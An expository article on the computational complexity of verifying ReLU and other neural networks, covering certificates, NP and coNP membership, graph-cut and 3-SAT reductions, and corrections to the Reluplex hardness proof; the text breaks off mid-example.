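# The computational complexity of verifying neural networks and its relation to graph cut problems

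## The basic ideas of network verification, computational hardness and graph cuts

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a neural network's output has a stated property for every input in a given set, not just for the inputs that someone has tried. Engineers want such proofs for networks in cars, medical devices and other settings where a rare wrong output can do real harm. Many verification questions are as hard as the standard hard problems in computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require. Some of the clearest proofs of this hardness start from a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) with links (edges) between them. Researchers turn the graph into a small neural network whose largest output equals the weight of the best division of the vertices into two groups.

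### ReLU networks and linear regions

A feed-forward neural network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant to get z, and applies a simple function to z. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, the hidden units, those between the input and the output, apply max(0, z). A hidden unit is "on" when z is positive, and outputs z. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs 0. Output units return z unchanged.

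A useful small example has one input and two hidden units:

f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|

At x = 3 the first unit outputs 3 and the second outputs 0, so f(3) = 3. At x = −3 the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 3, so f(−3) = 3. An input's activation pattern lists which units are on and which are off. Every positive x has the pattern (on, off) and gives f(x) = x, while every negative x has the pattern (off, on) and gives f(x) = −x. These two half-lines are the network's linear regions, which are sets of inputs that share an activation pattern and on which the network computes a linear function plus a constant. (At x = 0 both units are off, and both formulas give 0.) Every ReLU network computes a function like this, with flat pieces that meet at kinks.

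*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard bounds on the number of linear regions. A hidden layer of n units divides a space of d inputs into at most about n^d regions, and k such layers raise the bound to about n^(kd). A program could in principle check the regions one by one, since there are finitely many and the network is linear on each. But fifty hidden units that read fifty inputs can already produce 2^50 regions, more than 10^15.

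Many papers, including this one, count the output layer, so they call a network like the one above a "2-layer network". Counting only hidden layers is less confusing, and by that count a one-hidden-layer network computes |x|.

### Stating a property

Proving a network correct requires a mathematical definition of "correct", which is out of reach for many tasks. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of a network that classifies animal pictures. It would be extremely hard to define exactly when a picture shows a dog, and such a definition would probably make the network unnecessary. Other requirements can be stated exactly. A lender may require that a credit decision stay the same when only the applicant's gender changes, and an engineer who has shrunk a large network may require that the small one give the same answers.

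Most of the theory defines verification as deciding whether a network maps every input in a set X of allowed inputs to an output in a set Y of acceptable outputs. X is typically a box or a ball and linear constraints describe Y, as Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) note in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*. For example, the network that computes |x| satisfies the property "the output never exceeds 4" on the box from −3 to 3, but not on the box from −3 to 5, where x = 5 is a counterexample.

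The usual case is local robustness. A classifier computes one score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. It is locally robust at an input x₀, with radius ε, if all inputs within distance ε of x₀ get the same class as x₀. X is the set of these inputs (a box, if ε limits the change in each coordinate separately), and Y is the set of score lists in which the original class scores higher than every other class. Suppose a program labels x "large" when |x| is above 2 and "small" otherwise. At x₀ = 3 it is robust with radius 0.5, because every input from 2.5 to 3.5 is labeled large, but not with radius 1.5, because that range includes 1.6, which is labeled small. Local robustness matters in practice because very small changes to an input can make trained networks give wrong outputs. For example, a change too slight for a person to notice might make an image classifier mistake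 one traffic sign for another.

### Why testing does not settle the question

A single failed test disproves a property, but passed tests prove it only if they cover every input in X, and X is nearly always too big for that. For example, if each pixel of a 28 by 28 grayscale image can stay as it is or move one brightness level up or down, there are 3^784, or about 10^374, possible images to test.

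Two small networks from Bollig's notes show how misleading a few good results can be. Both have two inputs and three hidden units. One computes the larger of its inputs exactly, as

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂).

The other network has the same structure but untidy weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and Bollig remarks that it is less clear what it computes. On the positive inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), it outputs 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, so a tester might well conclude that it also computes the maximum, with a small error. But at (−10, −10), where the maximum is −10, all three hidden units are off and it outputs the constant 0.07.

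Random testing would catch that mistake quickly, but it can easily miss a narrower one. With three hidden units, a network can output 0 everywhere between 0 and 1 except for a spike of height 1 and width 0.0002. A thousand random inputs all miss the spike about 82% of the time. The problem gets worse when the network takes more inputs. If a fault sits in a box that covers a tenth of the range in each of 20 inputs, only one random test in 10^20 lands there. Random tests that find no fault therefore show only that bad inputs are probably rare, which may be enough when inputs arrive by chance but not when an attacker chooses them.

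### P, NP and coNP

If testing cannot prove a property, we can ask whether another method can and how long it would take. Complexity theory makes this question precise for decision problems, which have yes-or-no answers. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, on inputs of length n, its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^3, which rules out 2^n. For a verification problem, the input is a full description of the network's weights and the property. P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, and such algorithms are usually called "efficient".

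NP is the class of decision problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Given a list of 300 names, a computer need only look up 44,850 pairs. Without the list, no known method is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. NP does not stand for "not polynomial". Every problem in P is also in NP, since an algorithm that can find the answer quickly needs no certificate.

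The class coNP is defined like NP, but with a short certificate for every "no" answer instead of every "yes". The question "Is it true that no 300 users are all friends?" belongs to coNP because a single group of 300 mutual friends proves that the answer is "no". A "yes" is a claim about every group of 300 users, and no one knows a general way to prove it briefly.

Theorists use reductions to compare how hard problems are. A reduction from problem A to problem B efficiently translates each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Any fast method for B then gives a fast method for A, so B is at least as hard as A. To show that a new problem is hard, one therefore reduces a known hard problem to it, not the other way round. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Similarly, a problem is coNP-complete if it is in coNP and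 every problem in coNP reduces to it. Swapping the "yes" and "no" answers turns an NP-complete problem into a coNP-complete one.

Reductions usually start from 3-SAT, which Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes as the prototypical NP-complete problem. Its input is a logical formula made of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with OR. The problem is to decide whether assigning true or false to each variable can make every clause true.

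A polynomial-time algorithm for any one NP-complete or coNP-complete problem would mean that P = NP and that all of these problems have polynomial-time algorithms. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, but as of early December 2026 there is no public proof. The theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). He had lowered it from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it to 96% after both companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

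That hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c > 0, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI's algorithm of October 2026 takes time roughly 2^(n·log log n/√(log n)), apart from constants and a polynomial factor. For large n, this is less than 2^(cn) for every fixed c > 0, but still far more than any polynomial. Proving a problem NP-hard therefore shows that it can't be solved in polynomial time unless P = NP, but not that it takes fully exponential time. Older papers that draw the second conclusion generally rest on the refuted hypothesis.

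### Bad inputs and their absence

Suppose we want to know whether X contains a bad input, meaning one whose output lies outside Y. If it does, the bad input is itself the certificate, because anyone can check it by running the network once. A certificate has to be short, and real numbers can have endless digits, but for ReLU networks with rational weights and linear constraints, whenever a bad input exists, one with reasonably few digits exists too. The question is therefore in NP. The verification question is whether every input in X has an output in Y. This is the same question with yes and no exchanged, so it is in coNP.

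A simple instance is positivity, the problem of deciding whether a network with one output gives a value greater than zero for at least one input. The answer is yes exactly when verification fails for the task in which X contains all inputs and Y contains all numbers less than or equal to zero.

*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) uses reductions from 3-SAT to prove that several robustness and verification problems for ReLU networks are coNP-complete. The reductions are needed to show hardness because coNP also contains easy problems. An unsafe network always has a short proof of its failure, but if every safe network had a short, quickly checkable proof of its safety, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt. A verification program may therefore have to produce very long proofs for some safe networks.

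### Cuts in graphs

A cut divides a graph's vertices into two groups, and its weight is the total weight of the edges between the groups. The Max-Cut problem is to find a cut of largest weight. For example, suppose five vertices, numbered 1 to 5, are joined in order in a ring by edges of weight 1. Putting 1 and 3 in one group and 2, 4 and 5 in the other gives a cut of weight 4, because every edge except the one between 4 and 5 connects the two groups. No cut can have weight 5, because a walk once around the ring ends in the group where it began and so must change groups an even number of times.

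The minimum cut is the cut of smallest weight that leaves neither group empty, and in the ring it has weight 2. A common variant is to find the lightest cut that puts two given vertices, s and t, in different groups. With non-negative weights, this minimum s-t cut problem can be solved in polynomial time. The reason is the max-flow min-cut theorem. If the edges are pipes and the weights are their capacities, the largest flow from s to t equals the weight of the lightest cut between them. In the ring, with s = 1 and t = 3, one unit can flow through vertex 2 and another through 5 and 4. This flow of 2 proves that no cut between 1 and 3 weighs less than 2, so here even the claim that no better solution exists has a short certificate.

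Max-Cut is NP-hard and has no counterpart to the max-flow min-cut theorem. A graph with 100 vertices has 2^99 possible divisions, about 6 × 10^29, and no known algorithm finds the best one in polynomial time on every graph, although fast methods can guarantee a fair fraction of the optimum. The difference between Max-Cut and minimum cut lies in the signs of the weights. Reversing every sign turns a largest cut into a smallest one, so minimum cut is as hard as Max-Cut when negative weights are allowed. The function |x| links cuts to neural networks. If each vertex is labelled 0 or 1, then |xᵤ − xᵥ| is 1 when the edge between u and v crosses the cut and 0 otherwise.

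### An order of work

A useful first step in checking a particular property is to ask whether short evidence could prove it false and whether short evidence could prove it true. If only the counterexamples are short, the property is probably a coNP question, and the next step is to look for a reduction from 3-SAT or a cut problem. If a reduction is found, no method can be both exact and fast on every network unless P = NP. A fast method might still bound the worst output closely enough for the purpose, and the networks at hand might have some feature, such as very few inputs, that makes them easier than the general case.

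NP-hardness doesn't show that a particular trained network is hard to verify, because it concerns the worst possible instances, and the network may be nothing like them. Fortnow makes the same point about the whole field, that even if P ≠ NP, solvers could work well on the problems people care about.

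## Working out what evidence would settle a property

A property's complexity class depends largely on how its definition uses the phrases "for every" and "there is". One example can confirm a "there is" statement, and one counterexample can refute a "for every" statement, so it helps to begin by writing the property out in full. Suppose a network f has d inputs and m outputs, and linear inequalities describe the set X of allowed inputs, as they do for a box. The properties that come up most often are these:

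- Output bound (one output): for every x in X, f(x) ≤ t.
- Reachability: there is an x in X whose output lies in a target set Y, which linear inequalities also describe.
- Local robustness at x₀ with radius ε: for every x within distance ε of x₀, the original class scores higher than every other class.
- Positivity (one output): there is an x, anywhere, with f(x) > 0.
- Surjectivity: for every possible output y, there is an x with f(x) = y.
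- Injectivity: for every two different inputs x and x′, f(x) ≠ f(x′).
- Lipschitz constant at most L: for every two inputs x and x′, the distance between f(x) and f(x′) is at most L times the distance between x and x′.
- Identically zero output: for every x, f(x) = 0.

Unlike the other properties, surjectivity has a "there is" inside a "for every", since for every output y there must be an input x that the network maps to y. A single x shows only that the network reaches one particular y, and an unreached y is hard to recognize without searching through all the inputs.

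*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) defines verification as the search for an input that satisfies a given condition, which in practice usually describes a failure. Papers that follow this convention therefore call verification NP-complete rather than coNP-complete, the label for proving that no such input exists. The paper also proves that any condition built from linear inequalities with AND, OR and NOT reduces to checking whether a single output reaches zero. A complicated specification of this kind is therefore no harder to check, up to a polynomial factor, than a single threshold.

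### Certificates from activation patterns

If an output bound is false, some input that violates it can be written with reasonably few digits, but this requires a separate proof. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* avoids that proof by using the activation pattern as the certificate instead of the input.

Suppose some x in X gives an output above t. The certificate records which hidden units are on at x and which are off, so a network with 1,000 hidden units needs 1,000 bits. The checker does not know x. It treats the d inputs as unknowns, adds an unknown y for the output of each hidden unit, and writes z for that unit's weighted sum plus constant. For each unit it then writes down two conditions:

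- if the pattern lists the unit as on: z ≥ 0 and y = z
- if the pattern lists the unit as off: z ≤ 0 and y = 0

It adds the inequalities that describe X. The conditions and the formula for the network's output are all linear, because the pattern replaces each max(0, z) with either z or 0. Finding the largest output under these conditions is a linear program, which known algorithms solve in polynomial time. If the largest output exceeds t, the bound is false.

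Any solution to the linear program is a real run of the network, because the conditions leave each unit only one possible output. If the bound is true, no pattern leads to an output above t, so the checker rejects every pattern. Short certificates therefore exist for exactly the false output bounds, which puts the problem in coNP.

Consider again the network that computes the larger of two inputs,

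max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂),

and the claim that its output never exceeds 2.5 when both inputs lie between 0 and 3. The pattern (on, on, off) gives the conditions x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ ≥ 0, and the output becomes (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁. The largest x₁ in the box is 3, so the claim is false. To prove the weaker claim that the output never exceeds 3, one pattern is not enough. The checker must also solve the program for (off, on, off), where the output is x₂. Between them these two patterns cover the box, but a network with n hidden units can have up to 2^n patterns.

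The method works for other properties with small changes. For local robustness, the certificate also names the class whose score reaches that of the original class. For injectivity, the certificate contains two patterns, and the linear program looks for two inputs that have equal outputs but differ in some coordinate. For the Lipschitz constant, the certificate is the pattern of a region where the network is steeper than the proposed bound allows. For reachability and positivity, the pattern proves a "yes" instead of a "no", which puts those problems in NP.

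The argument needs a notion of distance that linear inequalities can express, such as the largest change in any coordinate or the sum of the changes. Linear inequalities cannot express Euclidean distance, and *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* notes that the proof fails for it. For local robustness, this is easy to repair because, once the pattern is fixed, finding the misclassified input nearest to x₀ is a convex quadratic program, which can also be solved in polynomial time.

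### Why the weights must be rational and short

The weights are part of the problem's input, so each needs a finite length. Complexity results of this kind assume rational weights because a weight such as π has endless digits with no repeating pattern.

This assumption also limits how many digits a bad input needs. When a linear program over a box has a solution, it has one at a corner, which is the solution to n linear equations in n unknowns. Cramer's rule gives each coordinate as a ratio of two determinants. If the coefficients are integers of b bits, each determinant has at most about n(b + log₂ n) bits. With 100 unknowns and 32-bit coefficients, that is about 3,900 bits, or 1,160 decimal digits. A computer can easily check an input with numbers of this length.

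For one-hidden-layer networks, Froese and colleagues showed in their 2026 paper that every linear region that is not completely flat contains a point whose coordinates are at most 2^B in size. Here B = 4d²(d + 1)(N + 1), where d is the number of inputs and N is the number of bits in the problem's description. For two inputs and N = 10,000, B is about 480,000. The bound is generous, but B is polynomial in d and N, which is all that membership in NP requires.

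Weights stored in a computer are already short rational numbers, so the assumption excludes no real network. But it leaves out rounding during the computation, which can change the answer.

### Evaluating the network and testing for zero

Running a ReLU network on one input takes polynomial time, but this depends on the activation function. A ReLU layer multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights, so each layer adds a limited number of digits. If the units computed z² instead, each layer could double the number of digits, and after 50 layers the exact output could be 2^50 times as long as the input.

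Testing whether a network outputs zero for every input looks like a typical coNP problem, since a single non-zero output refutes it. But for one-hidden-layer networks, Froese and colleagues proved in 2024 that it is in P. Take a network without constants, and write it as a sum of terms +max(0, w·x) or −max(0, w·x), one for each hidden unit, where w is the unit's list of weights and w·x is the weighted sum. (Rescaling w makes every output weight 1 or −1.) Each unit has a kink where w·x = 0, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. The test looks for a kink that nothing cancels:

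1. Merge units whose weights point in the same direction. For example, max(0, 2z) − max(0, z) becomes max(0, z). After this step, at most two units have their kink in the same place, and their weights point in opposite directions.
2. Check whether each remaining unit has a partner that cancels its kink. Because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, a kink disappears exactly when the partner has the opposite weights and the opposite sign.
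3. If some kink remains, the function is not linear and so cannot be zero everywhere. Other units can't repair it, because their kinks lie elsewhere and they are linear around most points of this one.
4. If every kink cancels, the function is linear. Add up what is left and see whether the sum is zero.

The six-unit network

max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₂ − x₁) − max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂)

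passes the test. Its kinks cancel in pairs, and the remainder is (x₁ − x₂) − x₁ + x₂ = 0. If someone changed the weight in the last unit from −1 to −1.1, a kink would survive at x₂ = 0. The algorithm can then also produce an input with a non-zero output, by stepping a short way off the kink to each side. The slopes on the two sides differ, so the network cannot be zero on both.

Froese and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that the test also works for networks with constants. It can also compare two networks with one hidden layer, because subtracting one from the other gives a third such network, which is zero everywhere exactly when the first two compute the same function. An engineer who has shrunk such a network can therefore quickly check whether the small version gives exactly the same answers.

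Testing whether a network is zero everywhere becomes hard with a second hidden layer. Feeding the output of any single-output, one-hidden-layer network f into one more ReLU unit gives max(0, f(x)), which is zero everywhere exactly when f is never positive. A fast zero test for two hidden layers would therefore also decide whether f is ever positive, which is an NP-complete problem. Testing whether two networks compute the same function becomes coNP-complete for the same reason.

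### Surjectivity and positivity

Froese and colleagues showed in 2024 that, for a network with one hidden layer and one output, settling surjectivity requires much less evidence than its definition suggests.

Let f₀ be the network f with all its constants set to zero. Removing the constant b from a hidden unit changes that unit's output by at most |b|, so f and f₀ never differ by more than a fixed amount. A continuous function with one output is surjective exactly when it is unbounded above and below, and changing its values by at most a fixed amount doesn't affect whether it is unbounded in either direction. So f is surjective exactly when f₀ is.

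Without constants, scaling the input by a positive number scales the output by the same number. Scaling up an input where f₀ is positive gives arbitrarily large outputs, and scaling up one where it is negative gives arbitrarily low outputs. Proving surjectivity therefore requires only two inputs, one where f₀ is positive and one where it is negative.

Surjectivity requires one input where f₀ is positive and another where it is negative. The zero test finds one of these inputs unless f₀ is zero everywhere, in which case the network is not surjective. If the output at that input is negative, we check whether f₀ is positive anywhere. If it is positive, we check whether −f₀ is positive anywhere. Surjectivity therefore reduces to positivity. Positivity also reduces to surjectivity, so both problems are NP-complete, with a hardness proof that starts from graph cuts.

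A certificate that f₀ is positive somewhere can be shorter than an activation pattern. If f₀ is positive anywhere, it is positive along an edge where linear regions meet, and d − 1 hidden units determine the line containing that edge. With three inputs and 1,000 hidden units, the certificate consists of two units, and the checker tests f₀ in both directions along the line.

With one input and one output, surjectivity is easy to check at any depth. Every positive input is a positive multiple of 1 and every negative input is a positive multiple of −1, so f is surjective exactly when f₀(1) and f₀(−1) have opposite signs. The function |x| − 5 is not surjective, because dropping the constant leaves |x|, which equals 1 at both points. Positivity is still NP-hard with one input and unlimited depth, since constants can create a narrow spike that the two evaluations miss.

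With two or more outputs, finding examples for each output separately is no longer enough. Each output of the function f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₁ + |x₂|) takes every value, but f never produces the pair (0, −1), because the second output is never smaller than the first. Froese and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they believe surjectivity is complete for Π₂P when there are two or more outputs. This class contains the problems of the form "for every short object there is another short object that passes a polynomial-time check". It includes both NP and coNP, and most theorists think it is strictly larger than either.

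Another question of this form is whether a ReLU network is the smallest one that computes its function. It is if, for every smaller network, there is an input on which the two networks give different outputs. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* shows that this problem is in Π₂P and leaves open whether it is complete for that class.

### Counting unsafe inputs

Counting a network's bad inputs is a problem in the class #P (pronounced "sharp P"), whose problems ask how many certificates exist instead of whether one exists. A list of bad inputs proves that there are at least that many, but when the number is exponentially large, the full list is too long to be a certificate. By Toda's theorem, a fast method for any #P-complete problem would give fast methods for every problem in NP, coNP and Π₂P.

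Counting the inputs that violate a property requires a finite set of inputs, so Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, round each input value to a fixed number of digits. In their small example, two values between 0 and 1, each with two decimals, give 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible inputs, and 8,951 of them (87.7%) violate the property. They prove that this counting problem is #P-complete. An NP-completeness proof does not automatically carry over to counting, because a reduction might turn one solution into many. They therefore check that in a standard reduction from 3-SAT to verification, each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one violating input.

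*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) proves that counting the inputs that satisfy a property is #P-hard even for binarized networks, whose inputs can only be −1 or 1. The reduction turns a formula with n clauses into a network with n + 1 units, one for each clause and one that combines them.

The exact algorithm of Marzari and colleagues uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a box contains a bad input and whether it contains a good one. If it contains both, the algorithm cuts the box in half and checks again. The number of boxes grows so fast that the algorithm can't handle even moderately large networks. The team also offers a randomized method that gives a lower bound with a stated confidence. For many purposes, plain sampling is enough. Testing 10,000 random inputs estimates the share of bad ones to within about one percentage point,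 95% of the time.

### Fixed-precision arithmetic

Real hardware rounds numbers, so a proof about a network that uses exact arithmetic may not hold for the program that runs. For example, suppose a network computes x/2 + x/2 and rounds each half down to a whole number. At x = 3 it outputs 2, while exact arithmetic gives 3. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, cite a case in which Jia and Rinard found inputs that fooled the floating-point version of a network after a verifier had proved the idealized version robust.

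Quantized networks store each number in a few bits, commonly four to eight, to save computation. Henzinger and colleagues prove that verifying them is PSPACE-hard when the specification can refer to individual bits of the output. PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time, contains NP, coNP and Π₂P.

The proof starts from formulas such as "for every x there is a y such that x and y differ", where x and y are each 0 or 1. The network handles all values of x at once. It outputs the fixed string 01 for x, meaning "x is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second", and a freely chosen string for y. The specification requires the two strings to differ in every position, so the string for y must be 10. If the formula is instead "there is a y such that for every x they differ", y must be the same in both cases. Its string can then only be 00 or 11,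 and neither differs from 01 in both positions. With k "for every" variables, each string needs 2^k bits.

A short problem description can involve exponentially long strings only because it writes the bit-width in binary, so that a width of 2^k takes about k digits. This limits how far the theorem applies in practice. In an 8-bit network with d inputs, a counterexample is 8d bits long and can be checked by running the network once. Verification at a fixed width is therefore in coNP, as it is for exact arithmetic. Henzinger and colleagues present their result as a reason why tools for quantized networks can handle only much smaller networks than other verifiers. But their improvements made such tools up to a thousand times faster on small image classifiers, which suggests that much of the gap was due to the verification methods. They also acknowledge that their specification language can express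 more than the linear conditions people usually check. Their best upper bound is NEXP, the version of NP with exponentially long certificates.

### Sigmoid and other smooth activations

The sigmoid function, e^z/(1 + e^z), rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and has no linear pieces, so there is no activation pattern to fix. Bad inputs may also lack finite descriptions. For example, a sigmoid unit outputs exactly 2/3 only at z = ln 2 = 0.693…, which is irrational.

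An exact algorithm may not even exist. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and order, and asked whether the same holds when statements can also include the exponential function. His question dates from the 1950s and was still open in 2023, when Isac and colleagues linked it to verification. They showed that an algorithm exists for verifying all networks that can use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh (a rescaled sigmoid) and a logarithmic version of ReLU if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes.

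*Verisig* (2018) shows that reachability for sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true. For networks with a single hidden layer, reachability is decidable without the conjecture, under mild assumptions about the weights.

Allowing a small error removes most of the difficulty. We can ask whether the output ever reaches −ε, for some small ε > 0, instead of whether it ever reaches 0. Isac and colleagues cite earlier work showing that reachability with such a tolerance is NP-complete for activations with a finite Lipschitz constant, which include sigmoid and ReLU. This is roughly because rounding the input a little changes the output only a little, so a rounded input can serve as the certificate. If the answer is no, the output stays below −ε and the network is safe. If the answer is yes, the network may be unsafe, or it may be safe by a margin of less than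 ε. Few engineers would mind treating so small a margin as a failure, so for most purposes sigmoid networks are about as hard to verify as ReLU networks.

### Graph networks and transformers

All the certificates so far rely on the network having a fixed number of inputs. For networks that accept inputs of any size, the smallest input that violates the property may be far larger than the network itself.

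A message-passing graph network takes a graph as input, and each vertex repeatedly updates its numbers using those of its neighbors. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange proved in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2023) that no algorithm can decide reachability for networks that classify whole graphs of unlimited size, if the vertex labels are expressive enough. The problem becomes decidable when the network classifies single vertices and the number of neighbors per vertex is limited. After k rounds of updates, a vertex's output depends only on vertices at most k steps away, and limiting the number of neighbors means there are finitely many ways to arrange those vertices.

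Transformers, the networks behind language models, read sequences of any length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2025), Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Lange showed that no algorithm can decide whether an idealized transformer, of the kind theorists usually study, accepts at least one input sequence. With fixed-precision arithmetic, the question is decidable but can still be NEXP-hard. Real systems also limit the length of their input. If the precision is fixed and the length limit is given as part of the question in unary (a limit of n is written as n symbols), a bad input is again short enough to be a certificate, and the question is in NP.

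### Classes by property and network type

Distances here are the largest change in any coordinate, and "complete" entries combine a certificate with a hardness proof.

| Property | Network type | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Output at one given input | ReLU | P |
| Identically zero output | ReLU, one hidden layer | P |
| Identically zero output | ReLU, two or more hidden layers | coNP-complete |
| Output bound | ReLU | coNP-complete |
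| Local robustness | ReLU | coNP-complete |
| Reachability | ReLU | NP-complete |
| Positivity | ReLU, one output | NP-complete |
| Surjectivity | ReLU, one input and one output | P |
| Surjectivity | ReLU, many inputs and one output | NP-complete |
| Surjectivity | ReLU, two or more outputs | NP-hard in general; conjectured Π₂P-complete |
| Injectivity | A single ReLU layer | coNP-complete |
| Lipschitz constant at most L | ReLU, one output | coNP-complete |
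| Being the smallest equivalent network | ReLU | In Π₂P |
| Number of unsafe inputs | ReLU, inputs rounded to a grid | #P-complete |
| Number of unsafe inputs | Binarized | #P-hard |
| Bit-level output condition | Quantized, bit-widths written in binary | PSPACE-hard |
| Exact verification | Mixed ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and logarithmic units | Decidable only if Tarski's problem is |
| Reachability with tolerance ε | Sigmoid or ReLU | NP-complete |
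| Reachability | Graph classifiers, graphs of unlimited size | Undecidable |
| Acceptance of some input | Idealized transformers, unlimited length | Undecidable |

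## Showing that a property is hard by encoding logical formulas

A certificate puts a verification problem in NP or coNP, which limits how hard the problem can be. Proving that the problem is that hard requires a reduction, and the oldest one for neural networks starts from 3-SAT. This reduction turns a logical formula into a ReLU network and a condition on the network's output, so that some input meets the condition exactly when some truth assignment satisfies the formula.

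### Gadgets for NOT, OR and AND

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduced a verification program for ReLU networks and tried it on a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An appendix to the paper gives the reduction. Each variable of the formula becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and small pieces of network called gadgets imitate the logical operations:

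- NOT x: 1 − x
- A clause: 1 − max(0, 1 − s), where s is the sum of the clause's three literals (a literal is a variable or its negation)
- The whole formula: the sum of the clause outputs, which must equal the number of clauses, m

Only the clause gadget needs a ReLU unit. It computes 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is the number of true literals in the clause, so it outputs 0 if no literal is true and 1 if one, two or three are. Without this cap, a clause with three true literals would contribute 3 to the total and could offset two clauses with no true literals.

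For example, the formula (a OR b OR c) AND (NOT a OR NOT b OR c) has two clauses, so the total must be 2.

| a, b, c | s in clause 1 | Output 1 | s in clause 2 | Output 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first two assignments satisfy the formula and the last two do not, as the totals show.

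### How fractional inputs break the construction

A network's inputs are real numbers, and linear inequalities can't restrict them to 0 and 1, because any linear inequality that holds at 0 and at 1 also holds at ½. If every input is ½, then every negation is also ½, every clause has s = 1.5, and every clause gadget outputs 1, so the total is m whatever the formula is.

This happens even for unsatisfiable formulas, such as the one made of all eight possible clauses on a, b and c. Every assignment makes exactly one of these clauses false, but setting every input to one half gives a total of 8, so the network's output wrongly indicates that the formula is satisfiable.

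Katz and colleagues saw the problem and tried to force the inputs close to 0 or 1. They restrict each input x to the range from 0 to 1, choose a small ε, and give each input an extra gadget that computes

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε).

They then require the gadget's output to lie between 0 and ε, and state that this holds only when x is within ε of 0 or 1. If that were true, the rest of their argument would work. With two clauses and ε = 0.1, a clause with a true literal would output at least 0.9, so a satisfying assignment would give a total of at least 1.8. A clause with no true literal would output at most 0.3, so the total would be at most 1.3. For m clauses, the two ranges of totals would not overlap as long as ε is below 1/(m + 3).

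But the extra gadget doesn't exclude any inputs, because its output is within the permitted range for every x between 0 and 1. At x = 0.5, it outputs 0. The input that sets every variable to 0.5 therefore still passes every test, so the reduction as printed accepts every formula.

### Sälzer and Lange's repairs

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out this error and replaced the gadget with

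max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½ = |x − ½| − ½,

which must output exactly 0. That happens only at x = 0 and x = 1, even if x can be any real number. Apart from the final −½, this is the old gadget with ε = ½. The important change is in the requirement. The old gadget reaches ε only at the two ends of the range, so its output should have had to equal ε instead of merely staying at or below it.

Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in Katz and colleagues' proof that the problem is in NP. That proof used the input as the certificate, to be checked by running the network, but did not show that a suitable input with few enough digits exists. Sälzer and Lange used the activation pattern instead, as in the linear-program argument above. Their journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), derives the missing bound on the number of digits from the same linear program,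 so the original certificates were acceptable. It also covers every piecewise linear activation, using a certificate that lists which linear piece each unit is on.

Sälzer and Lange saw no reason to doubt the theorem itself. They noted that Katz and colleagues' extended version, *Reluplex* (2022), repairs the gadget in a slightly different way but leaves the gap about certificates. They also found a similar mistake in a 2018 proof by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, which used the signs of numbers to represent true and false. Two numbers with the same sign can end up with different signs when the same amount is added to each. For example, adding 2 to −3 and −1 gives −1 and 1.

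### One hidden layer and one output

The repaired reduction needs a separate output for each input's gadget, plus one for the total. Sälzer and Lange went on to show that a single output and a single hidden layer are enough. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, their network computes

f(x) = (|x₁ − ½| + … + |xₙ − ½|) − (p₁ + … + pₘ),

where pⱼ = max(0, 1 − sⱼ) is a penalty for clause j and sⱼ is the sum of its literals. Each absolute value takes two ReLU units and each penalty takes one, so the network has 2n + m hidden units. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the question is whether f can equal n/2.

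The absolute values add up to at most n/2, and reach it only when every input is 0 or 1. The penalties are never negative, and at such a corner they are all zero exactly when every clause has a true literal. So f equals n/2 at the satisfying assignments and nowhere else in the box. For the two-clause formula above, the network has eight hidden units and the target is 1.5:

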